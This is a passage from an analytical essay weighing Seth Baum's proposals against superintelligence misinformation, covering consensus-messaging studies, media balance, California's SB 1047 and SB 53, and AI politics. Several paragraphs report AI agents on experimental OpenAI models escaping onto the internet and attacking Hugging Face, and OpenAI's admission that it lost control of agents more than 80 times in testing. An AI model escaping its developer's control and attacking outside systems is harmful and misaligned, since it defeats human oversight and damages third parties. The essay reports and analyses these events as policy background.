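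The argument's wording may explain this. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* says that the median members of expert groups often give extinction or similar disempowerment a substantial probability, "e.g. 5%". An earlier version, *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, gives a range of 0.4% to 5%. Before seeing any argument, poll respondents gave an average estimate of 24% and a median of 11%, so most of them were learning that experts were less worried than they were.

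Suppose a reader starts with an estimate *p*, hears an expert figure *e* and moves a fraction *k* of the way towards it. The new estimate is *p* + *k*(*e* − *p*), which is higher than *p* only if *e* is higher than *p*. The table shows readers who move halfway.

| What the reader is estimating | Before | Expert figure | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction or disempowerment from AI | 24% | 5% | 14.5% |
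| Chance of extinction or disempowerment from AI | 1% | 5% | 3% |
| Share of climate scientists who agree | 50% | 97% | 73.5% |
| Share of climate scientists who agree | 90% | 97% | 93.5% |

The climate message raises almost everyone's estimate because hardly anyone starts above 97%, while the AI message moves people towards 5% from both sides. If 5% is the best available estimate, a reader who began at 24% should come down, and only someone who wants the number to go up would see that as a failure. AI Impacts also notes that most of these expert groups have no demonstrated skill at forecasting, which is a good reason not to move very far.

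The poll is weak evidence about individual arguments. Only about 45 people read each argument in the main round, and Grace and Young described their work as small and scrappy. On average, the real arguments raised estimates by about 1.3 percentage points. The music argument was among the worst at raising estimates, but people rated it the third most compelling, perhaps because it is a convincing argument about music. The result for expert opinion is easier to believe than the rest of the ranking because we would expect it from the arithmetic.

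Communicators could avoid the problem by publicising agreement on a statement instead of a probability. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, signed by hundreds of researchers and executives, that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Someone who thinks the risk is 5% can easily sign that. But a reader who sees only the statement may conclude that the signatories think extinction is probable, when many of them may not.

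Some experimental evidence suggests that consensus messages can work for AI, although it concerns AI's benefits. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments by researchers at the University of Maryland, Texas Tech and Stony Brook. The experiments used the gateway belief model, in which learning that scientists agree changes a person's own beliefs, which then change what policies or actions the person supports. The messages made people think that more scientists agreed, and this was associated with more favourable beliefs about AI, more hope and more support for AI research.

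The researchers describe these effects on support as indirect. They could randomly assign the messages but not hope or beliefs, so the later steps are less certain than the first. The experiments also show that consensus messaging doesn't inherently promote caution. An AI company could use it to build enthusiasm for its products as easily as a safety group could use it to raise concern.

A smaller majority makes a less convincing message. Two researchers tested this with a message about nuclear power on about 1,630 Americans recruited online. Some participants read that 65% of scientists support expanding nuclear energy, while others read how many Democrats or Republicans support it. People who saw the scientists' figure raised their estimates of agreement by about nine points more than the others did. The more conservative participants were, the less they raised their estimates.

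The effect on attitudes is unclear. In one analysis, larger increases in perceived agreement were associated with more favourable views of nuclear power, but in another they appeared to make those views less favourable. Every participant saw some consensus message, so there is no untreated group to help settle this. The researchers also found that people lowered their estimates after seeing their own party's figure, which they compared to a backfire effect. This may again be simple arithmetic, because Gallup found that 39% of Democrats favoured nuclear energy in 2022, so a Democrat who had guessed 50% would have been right to lower that estimate.

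Field's 77% is closer to the nuclear figure than to the climate one. A reader who expected 90% agreement would learn that experts are more divided than they had thought, and one who expected 50% would still learn that a sizeable minority does not agree.

### Concern and action

Baum wanted people to hold accurate beliefs, but campaigners usually want people to act, and the best message for one purpose may be poor for the other. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans to find out which would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. The team, from the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, openly wanted to mobilise the public in favour of AI regulation.

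The test covered three messages on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and existential risk came last. It ranked last or second-last in most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Concrete warnings about jobs and children also did better than appeals to consensus on the same themes, which is another reason not to expect too much from an AI version of the 97% message.

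This method ranks messages well, but some theme has to come last even if people find all of them persuasive. Trippenbach and colleagues did not measure whether anyone's beliefs changed or whether anyone signed a petition. With only three messages per theme, the wording of a single message can also greatly affect the theme's average. One odd message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health.

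Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people who mobilise over jobs and children will create political demand for measures that also reduce larger risks. They may be right, but a message about jobs does not correct false beliefs about superintelligence, and people who want regulation to protect jobs may support the wrong regulation for superintelligence. Campaigners who want to put pressure on legislators have a reason to follow the ranking. It is much less relevant to Baum's task of explaining superintelligence accurately, particularly since he put the general public last on his list of audiences.

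### Balance in the media

Journalists often try to be fair by covering both sides of a dispute. When the evidence strongly favours one side, this makes the question seem more open than it is. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff called the problem "balance as bias" in a 2004 study of how leading American newspapers covered global warming. Baum proposes debating open questions instead, such as the merits of a carbon tax or, for superintelligence, how to regulate it and what values it should promote.

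Substituting one debate for another works well when the underlying facts are settled. A newspaper should not stage a debate about whether AGI projects exist, for example. But Baum hopes that the substitute debate will also affirm "basic information about the topic", and a debate about how to regulate superintelligence tends to assume that superintelligence is coming. In Field's survey, 42% of the experts agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Moving the argument on to regulation would hide a disagreement about how soon superintelligence is coming, which readers ought to know about.

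Balanced coverage of AI risk can also mislead by pairing guests with extreme views. Field notes that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, puts it at effectively zero. Viewers of a debate between them could easily conclude that experts divide into two extreme camps, when half of the researchers in the 2023 survey gave 5% or less and the rest gave a range of higher figures. Reporting the spread of opinion would be more accurate than either such a debate or a single average.

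Presenting objections seems to affect people. In early versions of the AI Impacts poll, which listed counterarguments with each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates of the risk, seven raised them, and 12 did not change them. Without the counterarguments, estimates rose slightly. These were separate rounds, and the early ones had few people, so other differences could have contributed. At Harvard, Kestin also raised counterarguments, but Soares could answer them, and estimates still rose on average. How a journalist arranges the two sides and who gets to reply may matter as much as whether both appear.

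Critics of superintelligence coverage also complain that it distracts people from harms that AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. They randomly assigned people to read five headlines and short introductions about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI, or to read none.

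The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In the second experiment, people who read these headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference was just short of significance after correction for multiple tests. The third and largest experiment did not reproduce this result, and every group in it thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

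Hoes and Gilardi's experiment has the strongest design among the message tests, with random assignment, a control group and a large sample. It is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction do not make readers less concerned about bias or unemployment. However, they measured opinions right after people read the headlines, and years of coverage could have a different effect. Critics also object to how newspapers use their space and governments use their money, which an experiment on readers cannot test.

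## What companies, lawmakers and political groups have done since 2018

Few of Baum's proposals about companies, reputations, law and party politics are suited to laboratory experiments, so the main evidence on them is what people have done since 2018. A case history can show that something is possible or that a prediction was wrong, but it can't show what would have happened otherwise. Most of the useful cases come from California, which is home to most of the leading AI companies and may not resemble other places.

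### False claims about a bill

In 2024 the California legislature debated SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener to prevent AI catastrophes. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, or more than $10 million to modify. Developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass-casualty weapons, and be able to shut down the copies they controlled. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) identified four claims by opponents that did not match the bill's text.

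| What opponents claimed | What the bill required |
|---|---|
| Developers must prove that no use of a model could cause a catastrophe | "Reasonable assurance", which the text distinguished from certainty |
| Developers could go to prison for failing to foresee misuse | Truthful safety documents; perjury means lying knowingly |
| The "kill switch" would end open-source AI | A shutdown mechanism for copies under the developer's control |
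| The bill would burden startups and academics | Compliance only from developers above the cost thresholds |

The most alarming claim was that developers could be jailed for perjury. Y Combinator, a startup investor, promoted the idea that they "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Brookings replied that a California court can convict someone of perjury only if they wilfully state as true something they know to be false. A wrong prediction about a model is not perjury, and prosecutors rarely bring perjury cases because intent is hard to prove.

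The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, objected to the clause in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, pointing out that perjury carries up to four years in prison. It said that developers would have to certify a model as free of hazardous capabilities before testing it, and that the certificate would cover whatever any user later did with the model. It quoted an example from Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, in which a hacker writes his own malicious code but asks a chatbot for a professional-sounding email to trick the staff of a wastewater plant. Ball thought the chatbot's developer might be investigated for perjury, which he compared to prosecuting Ford because a bank robber drove a Mustang.

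Ball's example fails if the developer sincerely believed the certificate, because a later crime does not turn an honest statement into a lie. But opponents had a point that the early text gave developers some reason to hesitate before signing. California's Penal Code treats an unqualified statement that the speaker does not know to be true as equivalent to a known falsehood, and nobody can know what a model will do before testing it. Changing the wording to "reasonable assurance" largely fixed this problem, and the final version replaced perjury with ordinary civil liability.

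The bill had other real faults. In the May version, someone could keep altering another developer's model without ever taking over liability for it. The shutdown clause was ambiguous until the last amendments, so fears for open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, had some basis. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, add that the first draft used unfamiliar legal language and that its perjury penalties were arguably unnecessary.

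Brookings thinks the false claim about certainty probably helped persuade lawmakers to replace "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", which is likely a weaker standard. But the amendment it considers most significant was one that Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, had requested. That amendment stopped the attorney general from suing until a disaster had happened or was imminent. Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed the bill, saying he shared its aims but wanted a different approach. The episode shows that investors and trade groups will spread false claims about AI regulation, but not that those claims defeated the bill. Ordinary lobbying may have changed it more.

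These claims concerned the text of a law, which anyone could look up, and not superintelligence. They therefore resemble Pinker's claim about AGI projects more than the dispute between Bostrom and Goertzel. According to Kohler and Klaus, opponents also dismissed the fears behind the bill as alarmist fantasies. This dismissal is closer to the politicised scepticism Baum forecast in his companion paper, but it is an opinion on an open question, and Brookings did not include it among the four misrepresentations.

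### Companies that warn about their own products

Baum wanted the public to reward AI companies for accurate messages about superintelligence. He drew an analogy with greenwashing, in which a company makes itself look greener than it is. An oil company might advertise the solar panels on its headquarters. Baum saw one benefit in this, because people may also learn from the advertisement that humans are warming the planet.

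AI companies have gone further than this imaginary oil company by saying that their own product could be catastrophic. During the debate over SB 1047, Anthropic warned that serious misuse of AI might be one to three years away. In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of it. On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

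Such statements make it harder to claim that everyone who understands the technology dismisses the danger. But a company that is frank about a risk may also more easily convince people that it has the risk under control. In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got onto the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade while misleading people about how securely it tested its own models. OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it, and later admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

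If Bonta is right, OpenAI described the danger accurately but described its safeguards inaccurately. The inaccuracy about safeguards would matter more to a regulator deciding whether to let a company continue. Baum acknowledged that greenwashing can let bad companies escape accountability. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has identified, according to Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*.

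OpenAI has also asked for more regulation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reported that the company wanted to toughen a 2025 safety law it had opposed. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, quoted its request that the law "be amended to expand safeguards". The request could reflect a real change of mind, an attempt to repair the company's image, or regulatory capture, which Larks accused Baum of neglecting. We can't tell which from the request alone. Whether OpenAI accepts rules that hurt its own interests will be better evidence.

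### A law against misleading statements

Baum expected little from legal requirements because laws develop slowly, much of the truth about a future technology is hard to establish, and superintelligence might make existing legal systems irrelevant. But in 2025, California passed a law banning some misleading statements.

The ban is part of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), Wiener's narrower successor to SB 1047. It bars "frontier developers", who train models using more than 10^26 computing operations, from making "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from" those models, or about how they manage the risk. Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model evading its developer's control.

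Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and may not mislead people about whether they follow it. The law exempts statements that were both made "in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances", so a sincere but careless claim can still break the law.

Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026) gives a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Only the attorney general can sue for it, and the clause names only large developers, so a smaller developer could apparently break the ban without facing this penalty. The bill originally allowed fines of up to $10 million. Lawmakers cut the maximum and added the good-faith exemption to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53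 (Wiener)* (2025). SB 1047 had been harsher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, with penalties of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or up to $10 million and $30 million for a model with $100 million in computing costs.

SB 53 partly avoids Baum's problem of establishing the truth. A court can find out whether a company ran the tests it promised without deciding whether Bostrom or Goertzel is right. But the ban covers only what developers say about their own models. Pinker could repeat his 2018 claim without breaking it, and a company could probably make the general claim that superintelligence is impossible.

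Another objection is that the ban encourages companies to say nothing about risk. A company cannot mislead anyone about a risk it never mentions, so a cautious lawyer might tell executives to avoid the subject in interviews and blog posts. SB 53 limits this by requiring large developers to summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. But it does not require interviews, where people are often more candid than in compliance documents. Altman and Amodei still discuss risk publicly, but the law may have made less prominent employees more guarded.

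The early accusations under SB 53 came from the Midas Project, a watchdog group. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the group accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that the company's framework required. OpenAI said the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, described a second accusation in September, in which the group said OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control.

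The attack on Hugging Face exposed a larger gap in SB 53, which did not cover it (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and lawmakers had narrowed some of the reporting categories to meet opponents' concerns.

California Attorney General Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). When he sued, the cover page of his complaint cited the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices in general, so a breach of SB 53 could still become part of the case. Four advocacy groups sought an injunction under the same law that month against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, in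 the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

Baum therefore underestimated how soon governments would act. California sued OpenAI four months after the attack, whereas the American government took decades to sue the tobacco companies. He may still be right about how long it takes to get a result, since the tobacco case lasted a decade. The California case has no verdict yet, but *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) credits SB 53 with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

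SB 53 also gives some support to Baum's hope that employees would restrain their companies, as Google's staff did over Project Maven. It protects certain employees who report violations to the attorney general, and a misleading statement about catastrophic risk is a violation. A covered employee who knows that the company's public account of a safety test is false can therefore report it with legal protection. But the protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage critical safety incidents, and lawmakers removed contractors from the bill. An engineer on another team who notices the same false statement may have to rely on other laws.

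### Reputational costs

Baum thought critics could almost always damage a misinformer's reputation, even when legal action was impossible. He expected this to work best on public intellectuals, who need people to take them seriously. But he advised doing it selectively, partly because critics can get a reputation for negativity or for wanting to restrict free speech. The paper, which Logan and Braga reprint, also repeats a warning to climate scientists not to debate professional deniers, who tend to be better debaters.

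SB 53 makes one version of this strategy easier. The legislators in Nyhan and Reifler's experiment made claims that PolitiFact could check. The Midas Project can do something similar with AI companies because the law requires them to publish their promises. It only has to show that a company broke a promise, not that its model is dangerous. OpenAI responded publicly to the February accusation, though this doesn't show that the criticism changed what the company did.

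In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organised a broader attack on Anthropic, a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. They ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included Pinker.

Pinker may have signed the statement without changing his mind about superintelligence. It criticises the conduct of one company, and a person who considers the danger imaginary could still object to a company that warns of it and builds the technology anyway. The range of signatories suggests that people with very different views of the risk could agree on this criticism.

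The statement also differs from the tactic Baum recommended. He wanted false claims to have consequences for the people who make them, but whether a company is "safe" is a judgement that nobody can check the way they can count AGI projects. Anthropic has been more open than most companies about the possible dangers of its work. If talking about a danger exposes a company to charges of hypocrisy, other companies may decide to say less. Critics can reduce that risk by making clear that they object to the company's actions, not its warnings.

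### Party politics

Baum urged people to present superintelligence as a nonpartisan issue, because American legislation becomes much harder to pass once the parties divide over it. He found encouragement in two bipartisan bills in Congress. Democrat John Delaney sponsored one in 2017 with a Republican co-sponsor, and Republican Elise Stefanik sponsored the other in 2018 with a Democratic co-sponsor.

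Much of what followed was also bipartisan. Kohler and Klaus describe SB 1047 as a bipartisan bill, and the California Senate passed an earlier version of SB 53 37–0. Florida's Republican attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI five months before Bonta, a Democrat, did. Congress, however, had not passed a comprehensive AI bill as of mid-November 2026, although Barmann notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it.

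The debate has nevertheless become much more hostile. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators. That month Encode, one of the groups behind SB 53, said that OpenAI had subpoenaed it in connection with OpenAI's legal fight with Elon Musk. The Midas Project also received a subpoena. Sacks's accusation could be a sincere worry about regulatory capture or an attempt to discredit regulation. Only the second would be politicised scepticism in Baum's terms, and an outsider cannot easily tell which it is.

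People and companies in the AI industry have also put money into elections. Leading the Future, a political committee backed by Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which favours stronger safeguards. Both groups set out to support Republicans and Democrats, so the split over regulation is clearer within the industry than between the parties.

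In 2025, voters did not divide neatly by party either. In a Pew Research Center survey that June, about half of Republicans and half of Democrats said they were more concerned than excited about the spread of AI in daily life. The survey predates the attack on Hugging Face, and it measured concern about AI in daily life rather than about superintelligence.

Engagious, a research firm, tested messages about AI risk on conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. It used dial tests, in which listeners turn a dial to show how they feel about each part of a message as they hear it. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that participants in the first round supported six policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. The policies included government testing, incident reports and a "kill switch", one of the most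 controversial parts of SB 1047. Conservatives were more receptive to specific measures than to "more regulation".

The first-round script cited Musk, Altman and Amodei's worries about catastrophe as a reason for people to worry too. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the story of the attack on Hugging Face, which most participants had not heard of, and found that this had "a sizable persuasive effect". The result is a problem for Baum's greenwashing analogy, because a company's accurate warning does little good if half the audience distrusts the company.

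These were focus groups, however, and Engagious published no figures for the size of the effect. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, so the new story may not explain the whole effect. Participants found the rival "techno-optimistic" script weak, but the industry's advertisers might have written a stronger one.

The new story also has an accuracy problem. Engagious acknowledged the "science fiction" quality of the risk, and participants responded by mentioning *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Baum had complained about journalists who illustrate every article on the subject with a picture of the Terminator. Bonta has every reason to make the attack sound serious, but calls the talk of rogue AI a fantasy and says that OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment. The attack is good evidence that a company can lose control of its agents, but it doesn't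 settle whether a superintelligence would turn against people. A message that treats these as the same claim may win bipartisan support by spreading misinformation.

Baum's advice to shame misinformers can conflict with his advice to avoid polarisation. His main example of shaming, the criticism of Betsy McCaughey, comes from a fight between Democrats and Republicans over health care. Baum quotes Nyhan's observation that false beliefs spread "especially among sympathetic partisans". Those partisans may rally round a politician when the other side attacks. Calling Pinker "unenlightened about AI" carries little of this risk because he doesn't speak for a party. Calling a White House adviser the same thing might persuade some of the president's supporters that worrying about AI is for Democrats.

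Critics can reduce the conflict by sticking to a specific false statement and applying the same standard to both parties. They can also start in private, as Nyhan and Reifler did when they wrote to legislators before fact-checking them. A safety group could send a senator or an AI company the relevant facts, tell them it will check their statements, and criticize them publicly only if they still make the false claim.
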